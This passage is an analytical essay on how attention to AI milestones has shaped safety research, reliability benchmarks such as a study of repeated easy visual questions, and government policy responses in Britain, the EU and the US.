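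Safety research has gained from the new concentration on language models, though not all research on AI's harms has. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), an analysis of more than 100,000 papers from 2020 to 2025, lists safety among the growing subjects and machine translation among those that have levelled off. In *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), which compares 2019–2021 with 2022–2024, the theory of fairness is among the five topics that shrank most. Some concentration on language models is reasonable, since they are the systems that governments now worry about. But researchers may stop developing approaches they would need if language models turned out to be impossible to make safe. Iranmanesh (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks were not a mistake, but that a field with one main standard of success overlooks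 whatever that standard cannot measure.

### Best performance and worst

Ordinary benchmarks miss unreliability in particular. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, tests 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time.

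The researchers then calculated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a set right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / 360

This is 1 for six correct answers and 120/360, or one in three, for five, so a single mistake cuts the score for the whole set to a third. On this measure the five best models averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

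The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. It also does not show that people are more reliable. People got the original question in each set right 90.8 per cent of the time, below the best models' score on a single try, and the researchers did not ask them to get 16 answers right. But the gap between the two ways of scoring is real, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

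Most of the milestones in the table show a system's best performance. Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences for the 1954 demonstration, and Claude's first 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis failed. Whether a best performance misleads people depends on the danger. A hacker can repeat an attack until it works, so people were right to worry about Mythos even though it completed a simulated attack in only three of ten attempts. But a filter that blocks questions about weapons and an AI agent with access to a company's systems both have to work nearly every time. Milestones are poor evidence of that reliability, as AlphaGo showed in its fourth game against Lee Sedol when it played on confidently after a serious mistake.

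### Has attention helped preparation?

People who think the attention helped can argue that it creates openings for new policy, brings money and teaches officials about AI. The cases support a modest version of the first claim. After ChatGPT, the EU closed a loophole in rules it had already drafted, and Mythos turned a plan for testing the government's own AI systems into an order about models headed for public release. Attention also made hasty action easier, as the short-lived export ban on Anthropic's models showed.

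The claim that publicity brings in money is true of AI in general but weak for safety, which has received far less of that money than capability work. Even Britain's taskforce, probably the largest new public commitment to safety after ChatGPT, cost a tiny fraction of what investors put into generative AI that year.

Attention has done more to train officials, at least where a government hired staff. Britain's institute is the clearest case of one milestone preparing a government for a later one. Britain founded it within a year of ChatGPT's release, and when Mythos appeared, the institute produced the best independent evidence of the model's abilities. The testing system that Trump ordered was not ready in time for GPT-5.6.

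The most convincing criticism is that attention goes to whatever is easiest to see. The biological thresholds crossed in 2025 concerned a danger that could kill a great many people, yet the crossings were mostly reported as part of product launches. The June 2026 order covers models based on their hacking ability, the danger that had just been in the news, and leaves out biology. State legislators acted on companion chatbots after children had died. Those laws may be good, but lawmakers cannot wait for deaths before acting on the risk of a pandemic.

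The complaint that attention favours competition over safety fits AlphaGo and R1. It does not fit the year after ChatGPT, when Britain redirected a taskforce from spreading AI to testing it, or the response to Mythos, when an administration hostile to regulation asked for early access to models. But Trump cited competition with China when he delayed the order, and the signed version was weaker than the draft. Schiff and Schiff's experiment suggests that attention need not favour competition, because legislators opened messages about ethics as readily as those about competition.

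The claim that attention fades held for machine translation but not for AI since 2022. The share of parliamentary speeches that mention AI was still rising in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and new milestones arrive before interest in the last one fades. Promises made when attention was high have not lasted as well as the attention. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, OpenAI disbanded the team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

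Within four years, attention has also moved from chatbots to China to hacking to mathematics. That may be harmless when the remedy is a software patch that takes weeks, but defences against a pandemic can take years to build, and they need officials who keep working on them after news coverage has moved on.
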